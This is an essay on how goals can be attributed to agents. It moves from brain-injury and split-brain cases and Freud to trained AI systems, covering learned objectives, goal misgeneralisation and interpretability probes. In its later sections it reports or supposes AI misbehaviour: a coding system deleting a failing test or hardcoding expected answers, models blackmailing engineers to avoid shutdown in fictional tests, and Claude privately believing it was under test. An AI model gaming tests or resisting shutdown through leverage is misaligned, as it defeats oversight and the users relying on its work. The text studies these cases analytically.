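Della Sala and his colleagues later examined a man with damage centred on the supplementary motor areas on both sides of the brain. During a test he saw an apple and a knife on the desk, peeled the apple and ate it. When the examiner asked why, the man said it was there. He agreed he had just finished a meal and the apple was probably the examiner's. When the examiner asked again, he answered, "Because it is here." On another day he emptied the examiner's wallet and read out the national insurance number, while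 agreeing the wallet wasn't his.

He was also asked whether he was hungry. He said no, then said he was, a bit. He may have been slightly hungry all along, or may have come up with the hunger to make sense of his actions. The review *Utilization Behavior* reports that these patients notice no mismatch between their actions and their intentions, and will say they wanted to do what they did.

The man did not object in any way to what he was doing, so there is little reason to suppose that he contained a second agent. The more serious alternative is that he wanted the apple in the ordinary way and had lost only the manners that would normally have stopped him from taking it. The examiner could have tested this by leaving the apple on the desk and taking away the knife. If the man wanted the apple, he would bite into it, but if peeling and eating were a routine set off by seeing an apple beside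 a knife, he might well leave it alone. The examiner could also have used an apple that the man knew was rotten, much as researchers devalue food in experiments with rats, to see whether he would still peel and eat it, which would suggest a routine.

Della Sala thinks that the same kind of damage causes both anarchic hand and utilisation behaviour, but that it affects one side of the brain in anarchic hand and both sides in utilisation behaviour. Patients with one healthy side can still tell that the action is wrong. If he is right, patients' own reports, which are the best evidence for a second agent, become weaker evidence. Mrs GP disowned taking the ice cream, while the man who ate the apple accepted it as his own act, though the same kind of process may have produced both actions. Whether patients feel that someone else is in charge would then depend on how much of their ability to monitor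 their actions has survived.

He compares both conditions to a mistake that healthy people make. A driver leaving for a weekend away reaches her usual road to work, turns onto it without thinking, and goes some distance before she notices. We wouldn't say that something in her wanted to go to the office.

### The boy who wanted two jobs

Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum to stop epileptic seizures from spreading, leaving the patient with a *split brain*. What such a patient sees to the left of the point he is looking at goes to his right hemisphere, which usually can't speak. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues found that patients would say they had seen nothing there, and then pick out the correct object with their left hand. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient called Joe, whose left hand drew a cowboy hat after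 the word "Texas" appeared on his left, though he had no idea why he had drawn it.

Joe's right hemisphere evidently understood the word. But he was drawing because an experimenter had asked him to, so the drawing isn't evidence of a separate aim. The neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued that a split brain shouldn't count as a split mind until someone showed that each half had its own system for valuing events and setting goals.

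LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, thought they had found this in a boy known as P.S. Surgeons had completely cut his corpus callosum in January 1976. Unusually, his right hemisphere could spell. The experimenters asked questions aloud with the key word missing, flashed that word in his left visual field, and gave him Scrabble letters. He couldn't say what the missing word was, but he spelled out his own name, his girlfriend's name, and "car" as his favourite hobby. When they asked in this way what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race". Shortly afterwards they asked him aloud what he would like to do for a living, and he said he guessed he would be a draftsman.

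The two answers are less opposed than they seem, because the questions were different. Many boys would name racing driver as the job of their choice and something steadier as what they would like to do for a living. The word ratings are better evidence. P.S. rated the same words from good to bad with each hemisphere, and the right hemisphere's ratings were consistently closer to bad. About a month later, when he rated a list of things that mattered to him personally, the hemispheres agreed exactly on 12 of 16 words. LeDoux and colleagues add that he was calm on a day when his hemispheres agreed and hard to manage on a day when they didn't.

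So his right hemisphere probably had preferences that he couldn't put into speech, but having preferences doesn't amount to pursuing goals. Even if this hemisphere did have goals, it would be a poor example of a *subconscious* process, because LeDoux and colleagues argue that it was conscious. Its goals could even meet Searle's requirement, which is only that a goal could become conscious.

Others deny that the operation produces two minds. In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) studied two patients who couldn't compare something on their left with something on their right. But wherever an object appeared in view, the patients could tell it was there, and they could locate and identify it much better than chance, whether they answered in words or with either hand. This was also true when they were confident of having seen it. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation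 divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, reply that two minds could produce the same results by passing each other hints. A patient called LB could name any digit from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but took longer for larger digits. He said he counted silently until one number stood out. Both hemispheres may also control the same hand. When "hot" went to one hemisphere of a patient called JW and "dog" to the other, his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but he never combined the words to draw a hot dog.

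LB's counting gave him a new route between his hemispheres after surgery had blocked the normal one. We wanted to see the anarchic hand find a new means in this way, but LB's counting served a task he had knowingly taken on. Finding a new means is good evidence that a goal is present, but it is no evidence of whether the goal belongs to anyone other than the person.

In 2020, de Haan, Pinto, Volz and nine other researchers agreed that the evidence was insufficient to decide whether split-brain patients have one consciousness or two. It is still insufficient, though new patients have been studied. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three people whose corpus callosum had been completely cut, and all three showed the classic failures to pass information between the hemispheres. A fourth, BT, had kept about a centimetre of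 the corpus callosum and performed as if it were whole. At the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's symposium *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* in March 2026, Michael Miller reported that some of the new patients with complete cuts had shown no sign of unified control in a version of Pinto's task that used eye tracking. De Haan, presenting the older results, now said only that the operation does not *necessarily* create two conscious agents.

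These tests measure whether one hemisphere can use what the other has seen or felt. To test for separate goals, experimenters would have to give each hemisphere a different goal. They might show the right hemisphere that red tokens earn a prize and the left hemisphere that blue ones do, then put a lid over the red tokens. If the patient's left hand felt around for a way under the lid while he said he was collecting blue tokens, that would be strong evidence that he was pursuing two goals at once.

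### Few patients and damaged brains

Pacella and colleagues knew of only five earlier studies of anarchic hand with three or more patients, and with so few cases, one striking patient can strongly influence a theory. The three patients they studied had such different injuries that the damaged areas of grey matter hardly overlapped, though all three had lost some of the same connections.

An injury may also create the process that it seems to reveal. Mark notes that an alien hand usually appears days or weeks after the damage, which suggests to him that the brain has reorganised itself badly in the meantime. If so, we can't infer that healthy people have the same process under better control. LeDoux and colleagues similarly caution that the case of P.S. shows what can exist in a right hemisphere, but not what normally exists there.

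Whether a movement counts as "apparently purposeful" depends partly on the observer's impression. When Pacella's examiners and patients disagreed about a symptom, they discussed it until they agreed. That is sensible in a clinic, but it means the records already contain some interpretation.

### Wishes behind symptoms

Interpretation matters even more when the patient has no known injury and the supposed aim is hidden. In his lectures of 1916–17, Sigmund Freud described a woman who would run into the next room many times a day, stand beside a certain table and ring for her maid, often for no reason. Years earlier, her husband had been impotent on their wedding night and had run from his room to hers repeatedly to try again. In the morning he poured red ink on the sheet to hide his failure from the maid, but he put it in the wrong place. During the ritual, the woman stood where the maid was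 bound to see a stain on the tablecloth. Freud concluded that the ritual's aim was to show that her husband had nothing to be ashamed of.

Freud's general argument, in "The Unconscious" (1915), is that dreams, slips of the tongue and compulsions make sense only if we assume that people have unconscious wishes as well as conscious thoughts. We attribute minds to other people on similar grounds. Freud therefore proposed to treat the acts he couldn't explain in himself as if they were someone else's, and to ask what that person wanted. He didn't conclude that there *was* a second consciousness, partly because the same reasoning would then lead him to infer a third and a fourth.

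The strength of this kind of argument depends on how poor the alternative explanations are. Mrs GP couldn't explain her hand's behaviour either, and a secret wish for fish bones would account for it, but nobody thinks that is the best explanation.

Freud had compared the mechanism that was supposed to keep such wishes hidden to a censor. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre objected that a censor has to recognise a forbidden wish to suppress it, and must know that it is suppressing it. The censor would then know the truth and hide it from itself, which is the same self-deception we were trying to explain.

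This is the regress of little people in the head again, and it has the same solution, which is that the censor could be very simple. If attention turns away from any thought that brings anxiety, as a hand pulls back from a hot pan, nothing in the person has to understand what she is avoiding. But a censor that simple hardly has the goal of keeping a secret, so Freud can answer Sartre only by giving up part of his claim that the avoidance has a hidden purpose.

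Donald Davidson tried to divide the mind into parts without treating each part as a little person. In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), he uses Freud's example of a man who moves a branch from a park path into a hedge. On the tram home, the man worries that the branch may be sticking out. He decides that going back isn't worth the trouble, and then goes back anyway. His worry gives him a reason to return. It also causes him to ignore his own principle of doing what he thinks best, without giving him a reason to ignore it.

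One person's wish often causes another person to act without being her reason for acting. If you plant a beautiful flower to lure a neighbour into your garden, your wish causes her to come in, but it isn't her reason for coming. Davidson proposes that a mind is divided wherever one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. Each part is a set of beliefs and desires that support one another well enough to explain some action. A part needn't be unconscious, since the man on the tram knows exactly what he is doing. Davidson also says that a part needn't contain a little agent.

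By this standard, Mrs GP's hand is a weak candidate for having goals of its own, because it is hard to think of beliefs and desires that would make eating fish bones reasonable. P.S.'s right hemisphere is a much stronger candidate, because it gave cars as his favourite hobby and motor racing as his preferred job, and each answer makes sense of the other.

Castelfranchi explains symptoms without such a web of reasons. Psychoanalysts use the term *secondary advantage* for benefits that a symptom brings, such as sympathy or an excuse to stay at home. Castelfranchi thinks the benefit is real but that nobody aims at it, even unconsciously. He doubts that neurotics are perfectly rational decision makers who have secretly weighed up the benefits and decided to stay ill. Instead, the benefit strengthens the symptom, as relief strengthens the anxious man's habit of refusing invitations. The habit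 sometimes overrides what the patient has decided to do, and she may then make up a reason for her behavior.

On this account, Freud's patient might have felt a little less ashamed after she first stood by the table, and that could have been enough to bring her back. She might have expected the relief, but her distress would have set off the ritual, and she wouldn't have chosen it to clear her husband's name. Castelfranchi presents this partly as a guess and says he isn't a clinical psychologist.

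If she had a hidden aim, we would expect her to have pursued it in other ways too. Freud thought she did, because her illness as a whole protected her husband from gossip and gave the couple a respectable reason to live apart. But Freud himself decided that all these things served one purpose, and someone who looks for a single purpose behind a patient's troubles can usually find one.

Treatment provides a fairer test of whether a symptom serves a hidden aim. If it does, removing the symptom should lead the patient to develop another that serves the same aim. Many psychoanalysts predicted this and called it *symptom substitution*. Behaviour therapists, who treat phobias and compulsions directly, have mostly reported that it is rare, as we would expect if Castelfranchi is right about most symptoms.

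## Where the objective lies in a trained AI system

AI researchers can run experiments that Freud could not. He had no way to repeat his patient's marriage and see whether the ritual would still appear, but they know what a system's training rewarded, can repeat the training with one detail changed, and can record or alter the activity of any part of the trained system. This gives them much better evidence about how a goal gets into a system, but there are also more places where the goal might be.

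### Four places to look

Imagine that a company trains an AI system to repair computer programs. Each program comes with automatic tests, and the training rewards the system when the tests pass. A customer later finds that the system has deleted a test that the program kept failing, and complains that it "wants" tests to pass at any cost. There are several objectives the customer could have in mind:

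- The designers intended the system to produce programs that work.
- The *training objective*, the quantity that training pushes up, was the number of tests passed. The finished system need not represent it.
- The trained system may contain a goal representation. The outcome it stands for might be passed tests, a working program or something nobody thought of.
- The system may be acting out a task or a character. Perhaps the customer had told it to get the tests to pass by noon, or to play a careless programmer in a story.

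*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes the *base objective*, the criterion by which training selects among possible systems, from a goal inside the trained system. If that system searches through possible actions and picks those that score well by some inner criterion, that criterion is a learned objective, or "mesa-objective". The paper compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people look for food, comfort and company, and many use contraception. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) defines *outer alignment* as specifying the explicit objective correctly, and *inner alignment* as getting the system's learned goal to match it.

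Hubinger and colleagues set a demanding standard, under which a system has a learned objective only if it performs an internal search. A system that had simply learned to delete failing tests on sight would not qualify. Their two terms also need an addition for language models, which can take on a new task or role with every instruction.

### Rewards and right answers

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that whether a system has goals depends on how it learned. In *supervised learning*, the training supplies the right answer for each example. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, learned this way to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. In *reinforcement learning*, the system gets only a reward, and its actions affect what it faces next. DQN learned this way to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score.

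The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a system acts if it has learned to respond to an inner state because that state correlates with something in the world. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. Butlin objects that AlexNet meets it too, since it learned to answer "panda" to patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas. But AlexNet seems only to perform a function, as a heart does.

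Butlin thinks AlexNet lacks sensitivity to *instrumental value*, the value an action has because of what it leads to. DQN gets this sensitivity from a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, *Q*, of the total reward that will follow each action. After each action, it corrects the estimate in the direction of this error:

*R* + γ*Q*(next) − *Q*(now)

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *Q*(next) is the estimate for the best action now available, and γ makes later rewards count for less.

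Suppose an agent at a junction can turn left for a reward of 1, or turn right into a corridor with a reward of 10 at the far end. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each correction removes the whole error. The first time the agent walks down the corridor, its estimate for doing so rises to 10. The next time it turns right at the junction, it gets no immediate reward, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for turning right rises to 9. From then on it prefers turning right because of the reward at the end of the corridor.

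AlexNet can't learn anything like this, since its answer has no effect on the next picture. Butlin says a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best also has no goals, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation. But a system trained by reinforcement keeps its goals after engineers switch off its learning, because its past learning still explains what it does.

Suppose engineers use supervised learning to train a copy of DQN that makes exactly the same moves. Butlin says the copy has no goals, because its training did not depend on where the moves led. Millikan reaches a similar verdict about an accidental duplicate of a person, which Butlin also accepts. Both verdicts are open to the objection that the difference in history makes no difference to what the system does.

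Butlin adds that his account isn't about goal-directed behaviour as opposed to habit, so an agent can have goals in his sense and still act from habit. If the reward of 10 is removed, the agent in the corridor example will turn right twice more before its estimate for the junction falls, rather like Adams's overtrained rats. Butlin also discusses R-Max, a method that stores where each action leads and how rewarding each place is, then works out the best sequence of actions before the agent moves. If the stored reward drops to zero, an agent using R-Max turns left immediately. Both agents have goals in Butlin's sense, but only the one using R-Max would pass an outcome devaluation test.

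Language models first learn to predict the next word of existing text. Their predictions don't affect the text that comes next in training, so Butlin concludes that they have no goals at this stage. He mentions that developers train some models further by reinforcement, such as InstructGPT, which learned from people's judgements of its responses, but he doesn't say explicitly whether these models have goals.

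Butlin's criteria give an unclear answer for InstructGPT. If a whole reply counts as one output, the training resembles the slot machine example, since the system replies, gets a rating and moves on to an unrelated question. If each word counts as an output, every word changes what the system has to continue from, and the training rewards words for what they lead to. The criteria more clearly imply that training can produce goals when developers train a model on long tasks, in which each command changes what the model sees next.

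A present-day language model has learned both from text and from rewards. Butlin allows that not everything an agent does is an action, so we have to ask which kind of training explains a particular behaviour. The system that deleted the test may have learned that deletion brings rewards, or it may have been continuing a pattern common in its training text.

### Ends that come from outside

Butlin thinks a history of training can give a system goals of its own, while Fourie draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. Aristotle thought that natural things contain the source of their own characteristic changes, as an oak does when it grows and reproduces. A wooden bed can burn because it is wood, but its purpose as something to sleep on comes from the people who make and use beds. In Fourie's view, advanced AI systems are complex artefacts like the bed. Designers, trainers and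 users impose their ends on these systems, and saying that a system "pursues" something only describes how it functions.

Fourie uses Aristotle's idea of *hypothetical necessity* to explain why such systems may still do things nobody asked for. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams. Similarly, if someone gives a system a long-term end where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources to achieve it. Other unplanned behaviour arises by accident, as when a man goes to the market for vegetables and meets someone who owes him money.

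On this view, all of an AI system's ends are derived purposes. But an end that someone else instilled can still become a goal, as with the child whose parents taught her to love music. Fourie could reply that a child is a living thing with an inner source of change. That does distinguish a child from a bed, but a trained network is less like a bed. Nobody arranged its connections one by one as a carpenter joins planks, and Fourie accepts that such systems can have feedback and can modify themselves.

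Hypothetical necessity also explains only the means to an imposed end, not how a system could come to pursue a different end instead, as happened in a video game experiment.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a figure runs and jumps past pits and monsters to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. Then they tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the pits and monsters, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

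Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The agent still avoided the pits, so it was not merely confused.

The accounts of goals give different answers for CoinRun, much as they did for the thermostat beside the lamp. On the selection account, running right persisted during training because it led to the coin, so it is *for* getting the coin and the agent is now malfunctioning. Butlin's account seems to give the same answer, since it ties goals to reward. On the feedback account, the agent's goal is the end of the level, because the agent gets there despite various obstacles. The coin and the end of the level coincided during training, as light level and safety may have for Okasha's plankton.

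The agent may not even have the goal of reaching the end of the level. If it has only learned to keep moving right, it is closer to the blue-minimising robot. A level that ended on the left would help show which it has learned, because an agent with the goal of reaching the end might turn round, while one with a habit of moving right would run into the wall and stay there.

Langosco and colleagues found that the problem became much smaller when they moved the coin in as few as 2% of the training levels. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why a few exceptions may not always be enough. Standard training aims for a high average reward. Suppose the coin is worth 1 and is somewhere other than the end in 1% of levels. An agent that always runs to the end misses the coin in those levels but still earns 0.99 on average. Training that stops close to the maximum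 of 1 may never correct this behavior.

The paper's alternative uses *regret*, the gap between the reward an agent gets in a situation and the most it could have got there. In the levels with a moved coin, the agent's regret is 1, the maximum, so training that minimises the worst regret can't neglect those levels. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive training that approximately maximises average reward, but not training that approximately minimises the worst regret. In grid-world games, existing regret-based methods resisted misgeneralisation better than standard training did, although they didn't always find the policy that minimises the worst regret.

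So the goal an agent learns can depend on things that aren't part of the reward. In CoinRun, the agent was always rewarded for reaching the coin, but what it learned depended on where the coin had been during training.

### Scoring a goal from behaviour

Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a way to measure such differences in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They ask how much better we can predict a system's actions if we assume that it is trying to achieve some particular end. We first give each action a value, *U*, according to how well it serves that end. We then predict that the system chooses action *a* with probability

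*p*(*a*) = e^(β*U*(*a*)) / the sum of e^(β*U*) over all *n* available actions

β measures how strongly the system favours valuable actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always picks the best action. For a single decision, the score is the average of log₂(*n* × *p*(*a*)) over the actions the system actually takes, using the β that maximises this average.

In a simplified CoinRun, an agent chooses only between left and right, and during training the coin is always on the right. The agent goes right 90% of the time. If we assume that it wants the coin, the best β (about 2.2) predicts that it will move toward the coin with probability 0.9. The score is 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2), or about 0.53. An agent that always went for the coin would score 1, and one that chose at random would score 0. But assuming that the agent wants to go right also gives 0.53, because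 both goals call for the same action every time.

If the coin is instead on the left in half of the trials and the agent still goes right 90% of the time, it picks the coin's side in only half of the trials. The score for wanting the coin then falls to 0, while the score for wanting to go right stays at 0.53. The measure can distinguish two candidate goals only if we test the system in situations where they require different actions.

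A low score can also mean that a system lacks the ability to reach its goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues therefore tested models on the parts of a task separately and estimated how well they could do the whole task if they used these abilities fully. If a model's skill at the parts implies that it could solve 80% of the problems, and it solves 60%, it isn't fully using its abilities. Most of the models they tested fell short. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging instructions made only a moderate difference. But the experimenters assigned the goal in every test, so the results don't show whether the models had any other goals.

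In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) report experiments in which a language model may have pursued a goal it was not assigned. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. It did worse on larger grids and ones with more walls, but rotating or reflecting the grid made no reliable difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps were towards the key. When there were two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67% of the time.

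Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned in training that keys usually mean progress in games. If so, the model resembles Della Sala's patient who peeled an apple because it was there. An association that comes only from predicting text wouldn't count as a goal by Butlin's criterion. Placing the key at the end of a long detour would be a better test than placing it near the route, because a system with the goal of getting keys should take the detour.

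### Looking inside

A language model is a large network of simulated neurons, and researchers can record each neuron's activity as a number. A *probe* is a simple program that they train to read a piece of information from these numbers. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the simplest kind with an imaginary network of three neurons. Researchers run texts about cats through the network and average each neuron's activity, which gives, say, 0.8, 0 and 0.35. For any new text, they multiply each neuron's activity by its average and add up the results. Activity of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3 gives 0.67, so the text is probably about cats. Activity of 0, 0.9 and 0.1 gives only 0.04.

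A probe can show that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. To find out whether an inner state affects behaviour, researchers have to change the state and see whether the behaviour changes too.

Ulisse Mini and colleagues did this in 2023 with a network that Langosco's team had trained to guide a mouse to cheese in a maze. They found eleven sets of neurons that tracked the cheese's location. By changing the activity of these neurons, they could partly redirect the mouse to squares that had no cheese. The mouse also tended to head for the top right-hand corner, where the cheese had been during training, so the network seems to have had more than one goal. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They found internal states that represented moves the network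 would make several steps later, and when they altered these states, the network followed a different plan.

These results are among the best evidence that a trained system can contain goal representations. They go further than Castelfranchi's triggered expectations, because changing what the inner state stands for changes what the system does. But both networks were small and played a single game.

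The evidence for language models is weaker. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the activity of GPT-OSS-20B. Their best probe identified about 70% of the cells and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. They conclude that many of its mistakes come from an imprecise picture of the grid, not from the lack of a goal. That is plausible, but two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open grid, so some of these matches could be chance. Overall, the true map also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one.

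Arghal and colleagues tried to change the model's behaviour by altering these inner states. They succeeded only when they altered every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. Altering a single layer had no effect. Changing every layer where the model reads the grid is close to showing it a different grid. So they found a rough record of where the goal square was, but haven't shown that this record guides the model's steps.

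Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that artificially activating well-chosen neurons steers a language model's behaviour about as well as methods that need special training. They also used neurons to help find behaviour that earlier training had hidden in a model. But an intervention that makes a model more polite or more hostile does not necessarily act on a goal.

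Other tools translate a model's inner states into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity in text and another copy to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. A better description lets the second copy rebuild the pattern more closely. When they applied this method to Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, they found cases in which it believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Claude may have been able to say so, and these states may therefore not be subconscious in the sense that the driver's braking is. But they show that a model's account of what it is doing can leave out something important, as a person's can.

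### Is the goal only in the description?

Rajcic and Søgaard think that all such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. They argue that goals have no natural level of detail, and that measures of behaviour give odd results when a goal is out of reach. If a mouse searches a maze that contains no cheese, no route is better than any other, so even the most determined search scores zero. The salmon and the dried-up stream raise the same problem. This is a good reason not to rely on behaviour in one situation, but we could also test the mouse in a maze with cheese, or examine its brain.

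Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to find goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's connection strengths which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in a network, because very different arrangements of connections can achieve the same result.

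The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. It covered only the raw connections, not the activity of a working network, where Mini and Bush found their goal representations. A person's goals would also be hard to read from a list of her synapses. And the networks were learning to sort data, which on Butlin's account gives a system a function rather than a goal.

In an experiment on mice, El-Gaby and colleagues found brain activity that tracked how far a mouse had got through a task, whatever the particular goal was. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. If they are right, probing a system for a representation of an outcome might reveal nothing even if the system pursues that outcome. But progress has to be towards something, so we would still want to know what makes the mouse turn differently depending on whether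 the reward is on the left or the right.

How well a model of a system's goals fits is a fact about the system, as well as a relation between the system and the model. In the simplified CoinRun, once the coin moves, no observer can predict the agent's choices by assuming it wants the coin. The measures do depend on someone suggesting the candidate goals, and a list that omits the right one will mislead us. No test will settle every detail of the goal. We can't say exactly which cheese a hungry person wants either, perhaps because her goal isn't that specific, but we don't conclude that she has no goal.

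Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to put systems in realistic simulations with other agents and watch what they do, without first attributing goals to them. Such simulations would be useful, but they can't cover every situation. Researchers would still need some idea of a system's goals to choose which situations to simulate and to predict what it would do in the others.

### Training that changes behaviour in only one place

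That idea is only useful if the system's behaviour is consistent across situations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that training meant to make Claude safe often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape its character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* describes how models from several companies blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training a model on similar scenarios stopped it from blackmailing anyone in them, but it misbehaved as much as before in tests that the training hadn't covered. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* similarly reports that training a model on documents about badly behaved AI made it behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model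 learned to reason through problems. In more realistic tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same as models trained on documents about badly behaved AI.

A goal can be narrow. A man may want to win at chess and at nothing else. But what he wants should explain the limits of his behaviour. He will play just as hard with unusual pieces, because their appearance doesn't affect who wins. If he stopped trying whenever the pieces were green, we would doubt that wanting to win explained his play. Similarly, a model with the goal of not harming people should show the same restraint whether the potential victim in a story is an engineer or an accountant. If its restraint depends on such details, it has probably learned a response to a type of scene.

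Training does sometimes carry over from one task to another. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misconduct in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. A change that spreads from giving advice to taking action looks more like a new aim than a new reflex, though the near-zero result came from a single test.

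A broader goal can also explain narrow behaviour. For example, a model that recognises a test may behave well in order to pass. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes this worry, but it also studied models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for. Surprisingly, they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so they weren't behaving well only to pass. OpenAI thinks the difference may depend on what a model believes a test is about. Perhaps a model is more likely to ignore a warning sign if it thinks it is in a game, as a person might be.

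### The network and the character

If a model treats a test as a game, its behavior there may be part of a role it is playing. Anthropic's *Alignment*, a page about the company's research team, says the team tries to develop the ideal "assistant" persona for its models. This suggests a distinction between the network and the character it usually presents. An actor who plays Macbeth doesn't want to be king of Scotland, even though he speaks as if he did. When Claude says it wants to help, the wish might belong to the assistant character, to the network behind it, or to both.

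One way to find out where a goal lies is to change the character. If a network plays a greedy merchant in one conversation and a monk in the next, and the interest in money disappears with the merchant, the goal belonged to the role. If every character steers the conversation towards the same goal, that goal probably belongs to something the characters share. The attraction to useless keys could be studied by telling the model to play someone who hates keys.

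Whether a goal belongs to a network or to a character it produces is a different question from whether a goal belongs to a person or to one of her parts. We can see what a person wants from her life outside her roles. A language model is nearly always responding to an instruction or continuing a text, so it may have no behavior outside a role for us to compare. If developers train one character so thoroughly that it appears in almost every situation, there may be little practical difference between the character's goals and the network's.

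Playing a role does not guarantee that a model is safe either. A model playing a ruthless negotiator may have access to an email account and send real messages from it.

### When someone says that a system wants something

The remedy for the customer whose test disappeared depends on where the objective lies. If the system was only following an instruction to get the tests to pass, a better instruction should solve the problem. If the company's training rewarded deletion, the company should change the reward so that a missing test counts as a failure, which it can do without knowing whether the system represents anything.

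If the system has learned the goal of passing tests, the company should also expect it to find other ways to pass them. Once it can't delete tests, it may write a program that recognises them and prints the expected answers. The company would then need to train it on many cases in which a program passes its tests but doesn't work. If the system had only learned to delete failing tests on sight, making the tests impossible to delete would be enough. If the company's brochure says that the system "wants to write great software", the customer learns what the designers hoped for, not what the system will do.

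The answer also affects who is responsible. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) point out in *Intentionality is a Design Decision* that the law doesn't treat AI systems as persons, so liability has to fall on people. They worry that when a system plans and acts on its own for a long time, the user may be too remote from its decisions and the developer may lack the state of mind that the law requires. They propose measuring how closely a system's behaviour resembles intentional action, and say that this isn't a measure of consciousness.

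Their proposed test rates a system from 0 to 4 on foresight, purpose, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence, then averages the ratings. An imaginary system that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision scores about 3.0, which puts it in the second-highest of five levels. They recommend that a lawyer approve the key clauses in its contracts. Developers could also lower a system's score by limiting its memory or how far ahead it plans.

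Nobody has yet tried the test on real systems, and the average could hide a dangerous combination. A system that scored 4 each for purpose, self-initiated action and persistence, 2 for coherence and 0 for foresight would average 2.8, which would place it at a lower level than the contract drafter. Chiappetta and Mahari recognise this kind of problem and suggest limiting what a persistent system may do on its own if it has little foresight.

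The score also doesn't show where an objective came from. A system that carefully carries out a customer's plan to defraud someone could score the same as one that learned the wrong goal in training. The customer would be responsible for the fraud, but the wrong goal would be a reason to question the developer about the training.
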